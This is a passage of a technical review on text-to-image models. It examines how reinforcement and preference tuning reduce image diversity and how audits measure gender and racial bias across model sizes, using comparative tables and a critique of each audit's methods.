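Tuning a model after its main training can make its images much less varied without changing its size. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The reward came from GenEval's automatic check, and training raised the published GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Zhang and Liu generated eight images for each of 200 prompts and measured the average distance between them in DINOv2's features. This distance fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24.

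Part of this loss is desirable, because the tuned model makes fewer wrong pictures, and those vary in many ways that nobody wants. The loss was largest for prompts about spatial relations, where the distance fell from 0.39 to 0.22. The model learned to put objects in the positions given in the prompt but tended to use one stereotyped layout.

Zhang and Liu also point to the training method. Each update favours the pictures with above-average rewards in a group of 24 from the same prompt. The denoiser can change how it turns random noise into a picture, but not the amount of noise. Similar noise usually leads to similar pictures, so reinforcing one successful picture also draws the results from similar noise towards it. Over many updates, noise samples that once led to different pictures can end up producing almost the same one.

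A penalty for departing from the original model limits this effect. In a version trained without the penalty, every picture had the same pale background, and different starting noise led to nearly identical compositions. The versions trained with and without the penalty had similar average GenEval scores, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

Rewards based on human preference can reduce variety more. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using the preference model HPS-v2.1 as the reward. Its diversity test has 3,200 prompts that explicitly request different faces, art styles, layouts or kinds of lighting, so, like Can-It, it measures variety on request rather than default diversity. Higher is better in every column below.

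| Training method | HPS-v2.1 reward | Style variety | Layout variety | Tonal variety | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align (the team's method) | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

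Flow-GRPO raised the reward the most and cut style variety by three quarters. It also lowered the GenEval score, which measures prompt fidelity. The tuned models produced near-identical faces and did not follow requests for black-and-white pictures. The reward model gives high scores to smooth, glossy images, even when people would not rate them so highly, so training pushed the models toward such images.

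D²-Align learns a correction for this bias, then tunes the image model with the corrected reward. It kept or increased all three kinds of variety in the table, but scored lower than Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1. The same team designed the method and the diversity test, so the test may favour the method. Still, SRPO also increased style and layout variety, so reward training does not necessarily reduce every kind of variety.

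Direct preference optimisation, which Baidu used for ERNIE-Image, can also make images less varied. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the standard version preserved less variety than a modified one throughout training, and that the gap widened as training went on.

Released models show a similar pattern. In the next table, the diversity scores come from the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, and the rating changes come from Artificial Analysis.

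| Earlier or base model | Later or faster version | Diversity before | Diversity after | Change in Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, original | December update | 0.197 | 0.151 | +110 |
| Z-Image | Z-Image Turbo | 0.194 | 0.139 | +65 |
| ERNIE-Image | ERNIE-Image Turbo | 0.169 | 0.123 | +10 |

Each loss is at least five times the difference between the two sizes of SANA or Show-o2. Expert raters in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) also preferred the updated Qwen-Image, giving it an average rating of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 2.70 for the original. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of preference training, because the updates may combine several changes. Z-Image Turbo, for instance, uses Z-Image as its base model, according to *Z-Image* (2025), but it also generates images in only a few steps.

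A system can be rated highly and still produce varied images. Google's Nano Banana 2.0 received an average rating of 8.71 from the same experts, and its diversity score of 0.245 is well above that of either version of Qwen-Image. Google has not disclosed how the system works, so the variety could come from the image model or from a prompt rewriter.

### Recovering variety without retraining

A prompt rewriter can restore variety by filling in different details each time. ERNIE-Image's 3-billion-parameter rewriter raises the model's diversity score from 0.169 to 0.241, and ERNIE-Image Turbo's from 0.123 to 0.221, without any change to the denoisers. Alignment scores fall slightly for both models, so some of the added variety may be unwanted. Extra text can also reduce variety. When BAGEL reasons in words before drawing, its diversity score in *OneIG-Bench* falls from 0.251 to 0.209, with the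 largest drop on short prompts. This may be because it arrives at much the same description every time.

Other methods change the tuning. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) presents DRIFT, which aims to prevent reinforcement learning from making pictures too similar. The paper also uses FID to compare the tuned models' pictures with those of the original models, where a lower score means a closer match. With two different rewards, DRIFT's FID was 5.3% and 8.8% lower than that of other tuning methods for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but 3.7% and 2.3% higher for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Increasing variety during tuning therefore does not always restore the variety of the original model.

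Adjusting the starting noise can also increase variety, without changing the prompt or the model. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 Schnell make strikingly similar pictures when they repeat a prompt. It then adjusted the starting noise for a set of pictures so that the results would differ, which recovered much of the missing variety while preserving the original model's quality. Both models could still draw varied pictures, but ordinary random noise seldom produced them.

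## What counts as social bias in generated images

A prompt such as "a nurse" does not specify the person's sex, age or skin colour. A model that draws only women as nurses and only men as engineers repeats a stereotype that viewers may come to believe, whereas a model that draws only round cookies merely lacks variety. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in real life. To measure such a bias, researchers must first decide what share of the nurses should be women, and they disagree about this.

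### The reference share

Representation skew is the gap between a group's share of the generated images and a reference share. For the prompt "a nurse", one of the two invented models in the table generates 95 images of women out of 100, and the other generates 80. The share of women in the training data is also invented, but the 87% share among US registered nurses is real, as Gupta and Brown (2026) report in *Newer Is Not Fairer*.

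| Reference | Women in the reference | Skew with 95 women | Skew with 80 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 45 points | 30 points |
| US workforce | 87% | 8 points | 7 points, towards men |
| Training images | 90% | 5 points | 10 points, towards men |

The second model is clearly less biased than the first when measured against equal shares. The two are about equally far off when measured against the workforce, and the second is further off when measured against the training images.

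The argument for equal shares is that a person's sex or race should not affect the jobs a model gives them. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes this position in principle, although its benchmark scores occupations against workforce figures. Smith and colleagues object that many automated audits adopt equal shares without justifying them. The target also depends on how researchers divide people up, since an equal share is 25% of the pictures with four racial categories and 14% with seven.

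Pictures that match workforce statistics would not mislead anyone about who does a job. But they would also reflect past exclusion from the profession, and most audits use American figures even though the models have users all over the world. Luo and colleagues call their own population and workforce figures "practical proxies". Some job titles, such as "cleaner", have no clear counterpart in the statistics. Women make up about 29% of US janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. If 20% of the cleaners a model draws are women, its skew is 9, 26 or 69 points, depending on which of these figures is the right benchmark.

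Training images are the natural reference for finding out what the model itself adds. Bias amplification occurs when the majority's share grows between the training images and the generated ones. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, calculate it as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. The model with 95 women gets 45 − 40 = 5. The one with 80 gets −10, so it reduces the bias in its data. The obvious objection is that a model can copy very prejudiced data faithfully and still score zero. Few developers release their training data, either.

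Even with public data, measured bias amplification depends on which training images researchers count. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Seshadri and colleagues found an average amplification of 12.6 points over 62 occupations when they used any caption that named the job. The average fell to 4.4 points when they used only captions that resembled the prompts and did not state the person's sex, and to 0.7 when they used the captions themselves as prompts.

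*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) requires each audit to declare its own target rather than endorsing one for all audits. This also makes sense for comparing model sizes, provided the audit publishes the raw shares so that readers can apply a different target. An audit must still decide how close to the target is close enough. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) used a band of 5 points around US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell within it for DALL-E 2 and 7 for Stable Diffusion.

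### Implicit and explicit bias

The nurse example concerns implicit bias, which *BiasIG* and its predecessor, *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), define as a departure from demographic reality when the prompt does not specify sex, race or age. They define explicit bias as a systematic failure to show a sex, race or age that the prompt does specify, as when a model generates a man for "a female construction worker".

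Both benchmarks score implicit bias by the angle θ between the list of generated shares and the list of reference shares:

Implicit score = (1 + cos θ)/2

A higher score means less bias. Shares cannot be negative, so the score never falls below 0.5, and this compresses the differences. Measured against the US workforce, the model that draws 95 women as nurses scores 0.998, while one that drew only men would still score 0.57.

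The explicit score is the percentage of pictures that match the stated group. Random and systematic mistakes both lower it, although the definition covers only systematic ones. Comparing mirrored prompts helps to tell them apart. The models in *BIGbench* could mostly draw a White husband with an East Asian wife but failed to draw an East Asian husband with a White wife. A general weakness at drawing couples would not explain this difference.

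Explicit bias overlaps with prompt fidelity, since checking whether a model drew the female construction worker a prompt asked for is much like checking whether it drew a black cat. A more capable model could therefore improve on explicit bias while its implicit bias gets worse. Suppose a small model draws a man for 70% of "male nurse" prompts and a woman for 85% of "nurse" prompts, and a larger one raises these figures to 98% and 95%. Explicit failures fall from 30% to 2%, but the implicit gap from an equal split grows from 35 to 45 percentage points. In *BIGbench*, PixArt-Σ had the best explicit score of eight models and the worst implicit one. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

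An image can show the right group and still stereotype it, and a matching score cannot detect this. *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) compared clothing in pictures of men and women with the same list of jobs. Stable Diffusion drew ties on 20% of the men and none of the women, and suits on 35% of the men and 19% of the women. Picture quality can also differ. Naik and Nushi found it was lower when the prompt asked for the sex that the model rarely drew for that job by default.

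### From prompts to percentages

*DALL-Eval* set the pattern for later audits. Its 252 prompts combine "a man", "a woman" or "a person" with 83 professions, as in "a person who works as a nurse", and include three that name no job. Each model generated nine images per prompt. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, then labelled each person as male or female. For skin tone, other programs located the face, estimated the lighting and matched the corrected colour to one of the ten tones on the Monk scale. The bias score is the average distance from equal shares across genders or skin tones.

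| Audit | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Gender classifier | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 252 | 9 | BLIP-2 | Equal shares |
| Seshadri and colleagues | 248 | 500 | CLIP | Training images |
| Luo and colleagues, *BIGbench* | 47,040 | 8 | Fine-tuned InternVL | World population, US workforce |
| Gupta and Brown | 100 | 20 | DeepFace | Equal shares, US workforce |

A percentage based on nine pictures has a margin of error of up to 33 points, compared with about 4 points for 500. Averaging over many jobs reduces the random error in a share, but not in an absolute distance from equality, because chance deviations in either direction count as skew. On the *DALL-Eval* scale, 0 is perfect balance and 0.5 means that only one sex appears. A model that picked each person's sex by tossing a coin would average about 0.14 with nine pictures per prompt. Stable Diffusion scored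 0.36 and minDALL-E, the least skewed model in the test, scored 0.20, so much of minDALL-E's apparent bias could be noise.

The wording of a prompt also affects the gender balance of the images. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" mostly women. Gupta and Brown pooled images from five neutral wordings for each of 20 jobs, giving 100 pictures per job and a margin of error of about 10 points. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) named no job and prompted two commercial models for 400 pictures each of "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases.

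### How classifiers distort the count

The classifier can only judge how a person looks, and nearly all these audits allow it two answers for sex. Its mistakes matter most when it makes them more often for one sex. If a share s of the pictures show women, and the classifier is right for a fraction a_w of women and a_m of men, the audit will report

s·a_w + (1 − s)(1 − a_m)

as the share of women. Suppose half the pictures show women. A classifier that is right 90% of the time for both sexes reports 50%, but one that is right for 80% of women and all men reports 40%, although its average accuracy is the same. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) makes this point about fairness measurements in general.

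In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers on faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompts stated the person's sex, which let the researchers check each classifier's labels. The columns marked "balanced set" show the formula's results for equal numbers of pictures of men and women.

| Classifier | Women correct, SD 2.1 | Men correct, SD 2.1 | Women reported in a balanced set | Women correct, SD 3.5 | Men correct, SD 3.5 | Women reported in a balanced set |
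|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 51.1% | 99.6% | 26% | 76.5% | 100% | 38% |
| InsightFace | 80.9% | 87.5% | 47% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 47% |
| FairFace | 96.8% | 98.9% | 49% | 99.8% | 100% | 50% |

If DeepFace labelled the images, the newer model's share of women would seem 12 percentage points higher than the older model's, even if both drew the same mix of people. DeepFace was least accurate for Black women, labelling only 32.5% of them correctly in the older model's images.

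This casts some doubt on the comparison by Gupta and Brown, who used DeepFace and found that the share of women was 7 points higher in images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than in images from 2.1. Their own check is more reassuring, since one of them looked at 50 pictures and disagreed with DeepFace on two, whereas the error rates in the table would imply between four and eleven disagreements. But a single reviewer and so small a sample can't settle whether DeepFace's errors affected the comparison.

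Other classifiers do better on generated pictures. The fine-tuned InternVL model in *BIGbench* agreed with human annotators on sex in all 1,000 pictures, on race in 98.6% and on age in 95.2%. Without fine-tuning, it was right about race only 74.3% of the time. BLIP-2 agreed with a human expert on 99.2% of the *DALL-Eval* pictures, but the expert had skipped those where the person's sex was unclear. On a collection of real, unfiltered photographs, the figure was 82%. Using training data as the reference adds more error, because researchers have to classify those images too. The gender classifier in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) was 97.2% accurate on its own test images and 90% accurate on another collection.

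Skin tone is much harder to measure. The best method in *DALL-Eval* differed from trained annotators by an average of 2.25 tones on the ten-tone scale, and came within one tone of them for only a quarter of the pictures. All three models it compared seemed to favour tones 5 and 6, which may partly reflect the method. Lighting is one reason measurement is difficult. Balestri notes that it can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the scale, and therefore corrected each picture's colours against its background before measuring the skin.

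### Pictures that no classifier can read

Small models produce more distorted faces, and how an audit handles them can change its result. Suppose a small model draws 95 of every 100 nurses as women, but 40 of the 100 pictures are too smeared to classify, with the same mix of men and women as the rest. An audit that excludes those 40 pictures would report 95% women, while one that keeps them in the total would report 57%.

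| Treatment of the 40 unclear pictures | Reported share of women | Skew against equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 95% | 45 points |
| Let the classifier guess at random | 77% | 27 points |
| Let the classifier label them all as men | 57% | 7 points |

A larger model with the same preference and clear pictures would show the full 45 points. So if the classifier guesses, the small model looks fairer only because its pictures are worse. For a job whose pictures mostly show men, a classifier that labelled every unclear picture as a man would instead make the small model look more biased.

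*BIGbench* and *BiasIG* allow an "unknown" label, retry the classification, and discard the picture if it is still unclear. This works if the unclear pictures have the same demographic mix as the clear ones, but if the model draws women less well than men, for example, a larger share of the women would be discarded. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with a setting that returns a label even when the program finds no face, so some of their labels may be guesses.

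*DALL-Eval* excluded a 120-million-parameter model from its bias test because the images were too distorted to interpret. It kept minDALL-E, which showed much less gender skew than Stable Diffusion but had worse image quality, with a COCO FID of 24.6 compared with 16.5. minDALL-E is also the larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters to Stable Diffusion's 860 million. Its gender bias may be weaker, but unclear faces could produce the same result. Researchers comparing model sizes should therefore report how many images from each model they could not classify, and check by eye whether those images show the same mix of people as the rest.

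## Whether larger models show more social bias

The audits described below compare released text-to-image models that differ in data, captions and tuning as well as size, and their results are inconsistent. None of them ran the cleanest test of whether size changes social bias, which would apply one audit to models that differ only in size, with the best guidance scale for each size and the same treatment of unclear faces.

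The nearest controlled evidence comes from networks trained on pictures without captions. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) tested two families of these networks, iGPT and ViT-MAE, in three sizes each. It measured associations in the networks' features, such as whether pictures of careers lie closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women. On average, these associations were weaker in the larger models, which is evidence against the idea that adding parameters strengthens stereotypes by itself. But neither family takes prompts, and the study did not test generated pictures. A text-to-image model could have weak associations in its features and still draw only men as engineers if most of the engineers in its captioned training images are men.

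### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown gave the same prompts about 20 jobs to four versions of Stable Diffusion and classified all 8,000 pictures with DeepFace. Men appeared in 76.4% of them. Even for the half of the jobs that the study treats as historically female, such as nurse, librarian and florist, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. Women made up 31% of the hair stylists in SDXL's pictures, compared with 92% in the US workforce. Women make up 48% of US scientists but 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the version.

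The shortfalls in the table are percentage points below women's share of the US workforce. The skew column gives the average distance from an equal split. SDXL's size is its developers' count, which is slightly above the Amazon team's 2.4 billion.

| Version | Denoiser | Pictures of men | Women's shortfall, all jobs | Women's shortfall, historically female jobs | Skew against equal shares | White people |
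|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9B | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 | 28.9 | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.9B | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 | 31.5 | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 2.6B | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 32.5 | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2B | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 62.0% |

The study's headline finding is that the models underrepresent women by 20 to 46 points on average, but this range combines two different averages. The 20-point figure is the best version's average across all 20 jobs, while the 46-point figure is the worst version's average across only the historically female jobs. Across all the jobs, the range is 20 to 31 points.

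Size does not explain the differences between versions. SDXL has the largest denoiser and generates the highest share of men, but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is only about 23% smaller and generates the lowest. The two small versions average 77% men and the two larger ones 76%. Release date does not explain the differences either, since the share of men rises up to SDXL and then falls. Four models with roughly two distinct sizes could not establish a trend anyway.

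Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved only on the historically female jobs. The share of men fell from 76–83% in earlier versions to 45% among teachers, and from 71–80% to 45% among social workers. In the other ten jobs, the published averages imply that all four versions drew between 94% and 97% men, while men average about 80% of the actual workforce. The share of men among pilots rose from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98%. This is why the newest version is much closer than Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the workforce's gender split but no closer to an equal split.

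DeepFace's errors could explain the improvement. If it made errors at the rates Doh and colleagues measured for versions 2.1 and 3.5, the true share of women would be about 44% for version 2.1 and 39% for version 3 Medium, making the newer model more skewed. However, Gupta and Brown's small manual check found too few errors to reverse the result in this way.

The study also used a guidance scale of 7.5 and a picture size of 512 by 512 pixels for every version. SDXL's native size is 1024 by 1024, so the smaller size may have affected its pictures more than those of the older models.

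Another finding is that newer versions depend more on how a prompt is worded, though much of this could be chance. The standard deviation of men's share across the five phrasings rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in 3 Medium, but each phrasing produced only 20 pictures per job. With so few pictures, random variation alone gives a standard deviation of about 11 points when a job is evenly split, and about 5 when 95% of the pictures show men. A version that draws a more even mix of men and women as teachers and social workers would therefore seem more sensitive to wording even if it were not.

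The share of White people rose with each generation, from 56.7% to 62.0%. Gupta and Brown did not analyse race in detail, but the increase came in the same version that depicted more women, so a model can improve on sex without improving on race.

### One benchmark in two papers

*BIGbench* and *BiasIG* are two versions of one project, so they count as one piece of evidence. They use the same 47,040 prompts and eight models, and their implicit bias scores are identical to the second decimal place. In the next table, higher scores mean less bias, both when the prompt doesn't name a social group (implicit) and when it does (explicit).

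| Model | Implicit score | Explicit score |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 89.32 | 92.53 |
| Stable Cascade | 88.91 | 87.25 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 87.81 | 88.99 |
| LCM-SDXL | 86.87 | 88.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.64 | 87.91 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 85.76 | 87.33 |
| Playground 2.5 | 84.79 | 92.28 |
| PixArt-Σ | 82.35 | 95.67 |

Luo and colleagues report that more advanced models have slightly less explicit bias. SDXL, Playground 2.5 and PixArt-Σ score four to eight points higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5, although Stable Cascade scores slightly lower. Greater size is unlikely to be the cause, because PixArt-Σ scores best and its denoiser has only 0.6 billion parameters. Since explicit bias overlaps with prompt fidelity, the improvement may simply reflect better captions and text handling.

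For implicit bias, the team found that the models came closest to the reference shares for sex and were furthest from them for race. For the prompt "an attractive person", for example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated White people in 79% of its pictures, SDXL in 95% and PixArt-Σ in all of them. All four newer models for which the team gives figures generated a larger share of White people on this prompt than the oldest model did. Nearly everyone pictured was also young.

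The claim that sex is fairly balanced needs more caution. Gupta and Brown found a heavy male skew in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which are both in this benchmark too. The scoring formula probably explains much of the disagreement. If the reference is an equal split between men and women, a model that draws only men still scores 85 out of 100. With four equally large racial groups, a model that draws only one scores 75. The formula therefore penalises complete exclusion less for sex than for race, and 85 is within the range of the overall scores in the table.

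#### Did PixArt's limited capacity make it more biased?

In *BiasIG*, Luo and colleagues attribute PixArt-Σ's low implicit score to "limited capacity" after training on a much smaller dataset. *BIGbench* reports the same score but mentions only the smaller dataset as the reason. Neither paper tests its explanation by changing the model's size or its data.

Capacity is the weaker explanation. PixArt-Σ has the best explicit score, so it can draw people of different sexes, races and ages when the prompt asks for them. It draws a narrow range of people when the prompt leaves the choice open, and a shortage of parameters does not obviously explain that. The other scores do not follow size either. SDXL and its three faster versions have the same number of parameters, yet their implicit scores differ by up to 3.6 points, almost as much as the 4.3-point gap between PixArt-Σ and the somewhat larger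 Stable Diffusion 1.5.

All three faster versions of SDXL scored lower than the original on both the explicit and implicit measures, and Luo and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies bias. A general loss of prompt fidelity could also explain the lower explicit scores. If so, the faster models would also make more mistakes about objects and colours. The lower implicit scores are harder to explain by a loss of fidelity.

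The benchmark also separates two kinds of skew by comparing flattering prompts, such as "a rich person", with unflattering ones, such as "a poor person". The team calls it ignorance if a model draws too many White people for both, and discrimination if it draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor". On a scale where 50 is an even mixture and higher values mean more discrimination, all eight models scored between 62.5 and 65.7. PixArt-Σ, at 64.9, was close to Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 64.0 and SDXL at 62.5, so the score hardly changed across a fourfold range of model sizes.

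### Everyday prompts and 365 occupations

Most audits cover only jobs. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, also covered daily activities, places and objects, with prompts such as "a person and a pillow". They wrote 3,217 neutral prompts and made 200 pictures for each prompt with each of five models. After removing pictures with no clearly male or female person, or with both men and women, they had about 2.3 million left. Their classifier correctly labelled 228 of 229 people in a test on human-labelled photographs.

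The five models shared the same stereotypes. On average, women appeared in about 88% of pictures of baby care, 83% of shopping and 3% of mowing the lawn. About 9% of people playing computer games were women. Occupations were even more divided, with women in 96% of pictures of nursing and almost none of installers.

Girrbach and colleagues conclude that larger models are not noticeably less biased than smaller ones, but their results for occupations suggest a stronger claim. For 365 jobs with US workforce figures, they checked whether each model exaggerated the majority gender's share, for example by showing more than 70% men for a job that is 70% male. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

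| Model | Denoiser | Male-majority jobs amplified (of 187) | Female-majority jobs amplified (of 178) | All jobs amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2B | 153 | 73 | 62% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2.5B | 148 | 75 | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8B | 159 | 94 | 69% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12B | 161 | 108 | 74% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 12B | 165 | 113 | 76% |

The 8-billion-parameter model amplified the majority in more jobs than the two small models, and the two 12-billion-parameter models did so in even more. The two largest come from a different developer, so their data or tuning may explain the further increase. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large are a better comparison because they share a developer and a generation. Large amplified the majority in 253 jobs and Medium in 223. Large also ran at a lower guidance scale, 3.5 compared with 4.5. If stronger guidance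 favours typical examples, this would have narrowed the gap.

These are the clearest signs in any of the audits that a larger model might stereotype more, but the measure is crude because it records only the direction of a change, not how large it is. Women are 87% of US nurses, so a model that draws 88% women and one that draws only women count equally as amplifying the majority. The two versions of 3.5 may differ in training as well as size.

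The difference is greatest in jobs that women mostly do. The smaller models often drew too few women in these jobs, which the measure counts as less bias. A general tendency to draw men can therefore improve a model's score. The larger models may have less of this tendency and link sex more strongly to occupation.

Household chores do not fit this explanation well. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 Schnell generally generated more men doing laundry, washing dishes and cleaning than the other models did, so their pictures of housework were less traditional. The order of the prompts from most male to most female was still much the same across all five models, especially for activities and occupations.

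### More uniform pictures or sharper stereotypes

A model can draw a less diverse set of people without linking particular groups more strongly to status. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with FLUX.1, which has about 14 times as many parameters. They generated about 16,000 pictures on 160 topics and had people label them. Of the people Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew in well-paid roles such as doctor and chief executive, 70% were White and 3% were Latino. In lower-paid roles such as janitor and farmer, 43% were White and 32% were Latino. FLUX.1 showed little racial difference between the two groups of roles because it drew mostly White people in both.

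The pattern for sex was similar when the prompts described personal qualities. In Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures, 37% of the people were men when the prompt used flattering words such as "smart" and "successful", and about 90% were men when it used unflattering ones such as "ignorant". For FLUX.1, the figures were 67% and 88%. The newer model, FLUX.1, therefore had a much smaller gap between flattering and unflattering words (less "discrimination", in *BIGbench*'s terms) but produced fewer women overall (more "ignorance"). Whether it is more biased on this test depends on which of the two an audit measures.

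In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested whether stereotypes persist when the prompt places a person outside their workplace. They wrote 1,656 prompts covering 92 occupations, some with a suitable setting and others with an unrelated one, such as a supermarket. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image generated 66,240 pictures from these prompts. Changing the setting had little effect on the people depicted. Across all the settings, all four models drew women in about 99% of their pictures of nurses and men in at least 94% of their pictures of mechanics.

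Kolli and colleagues do not compare the models by size, but they list the share of the dominant sex for 24 roles in which that sex was especially stable. Without "waitress" and "seamstress", whose names already state the sex, the share averages 96.5% for SDXL, 96.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 95.7% for FLUX.1 and 99.3% for Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image, with 20 billion parameters, is the most uniform, but FLUX.1, with 12 billion, is slightly less uniform than the much smaller SDXL. The shares for these roles are all close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences, and roles with a less consistent sex might rank the models differently.

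Scientist is one of the few roles listed with a large gap between models. Men made up 83% of the scientists generated by SDXL, 82% of those by Stable Diffusion 3.5, 96% of those by FLUX.1 and all of those by Qwen-Image. Women, though, made up all of the housekeepers generated by SDXL and Qwen-Image and only 86% of those by FLUX.1.

The study also measured how concentrated each attribute was on a single value, using one minus the normalised entropy (the reverse of the GRADE score). Across all roles and settings, age scored 0.978 out of 1, so almost everyone belonged to the same age group. For all attributes together, unrelated settings raised the concentration from 0.452 to 0.499 when the team pooled the pictures of every role, but lowered it slightly within individual roles, from 0.724 to 0.694. Unrelated settings therefore seem to shift different occupations towards the same default without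 making any one occupation more uniform.

### Objects drawn for different groups

Stereotypes also affect pictures without people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) prompted five models for eight kinds of object, first without mentioning a group and then with "for women", "for elderly" or one of seven other groups added. A vision-language model recorded each object's colour, shape and other features. FLUX.2 Pro drew rose gold laptops for women, and GPT Image-1 printed "Black is Beautiful" on cups for Black people. Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro drew menstrual cups when asked for a "cup for women".

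The shift in the table is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the features in the neutral pictures and those in the pictures for a group, averaged here over the nine groups. It is 0 when the mix of features is the same in both sets and 1 when the sets have no features in common. Concentration is 1 when every picture from a prompt has the same features. Every prompt asked for a single product and no people, and the last column gives the share of pictures that didn't match this request.

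| Model | Denoiser | Shift from neutral | Concentration | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 2.6B | 0.22 | 0.40 | 56.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 20B | 0.24 | 0.63 | very few |
| FLUX.2 Pro | not disclosed | 0.27 | 0.51 | very few |
| Imagen 4 | not disclosed | 0.31 | 0.34 | 22.2% |
| GPT Image-1 | not disclosed | 0.31 | 0.55 | very few |

The group named in the prompt had the least effect on the objects generated by SDXL, the oldest model. Choi and colleagues attribute the apparent diversity of SDXL and Imagen 4 to poor prompt adherence. This makes sense for SDXL, since a model that fails to follow "no people" may also fail to follow "for women". A more faithful model would reflect "for women" in the design of a laptop, and may do so with a stereotype. Better prompt fidelity could then increase this kind of bias even if the model's underlying associations stayed the same.

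This explanation is incomplete, because Imagen 4 broke the rule far more often than Qwen-Image, yet the objects in its pictures changed more. Repeating the comparison with only the pictures that followed the prompt would help separate stereotyping from failure to follow the prompt. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) takes a related approach, measuring skewed output and missed prompts separately. Only two of the five models in the object audit have published parameter counts, and their shifts are almost equal.

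On average, the objects generated from neutral prompts were most similar to those for middle-aged people and White people, and least similar to those for elderly people and women.

### How added instructions hide a model's defaults

An audit of a commercial service may measure its prompt handling instead of its image model. Suppose a denoiser draws men for 98% of "firefighter" prompts but follows a stated sex 95% of the time. If the service secretly adds "female" to half of these prompts and "male" to the other half, 50% of the audited images will show women. A second denoiser that never draws a female firefighter by default would produce the same result if it followed the added words equally well, so the audit would not reveal the difference between the two, whatever their sizes.

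*BIGbench* and *BiasIG* tested the methods FairDiffusion and PreciseDebias on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both methods add sex, race or age to the prompt in chosen proportions. FairDiffusion raised the implicit score from 86.6 to 89.2, and PreciseDebias raised it to 93.4. The 6.8-point gain from PreciseDebias is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the eight ordinary models, and it put Stable Diffusion 1.5 ahead of all the others, though its denoiser is one of the smallest in the test.

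This complicates Gupta and Brown's brief test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1. Across five jobs, about 70% of its pictures showed men, compared with 84% for the four versions of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 80% of its programmers and 70% of its firefighters, compared with at least 94% of both for the open models. The model may have more balanced defaults, or the service may reword prompts before the model receives them. The test cannot distinguish these explanations. With only 20 pictures per job, most of the figures for individual jobs also have margins of error of around 20 points.

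Adding an instruction to a prompt can also shift attributes the instruction does not mention. Luo and colleagues prompted SDXL-Turbo for "tennis player" and got 51% women. When the prompt also named a race, the share of women was 56% for White players, 40% for Black players, 35% for East Asian players and 22% for South Asian players. A service that added each of these groups to the prompt equally often would balance the races but cut the share of women to about 38%.

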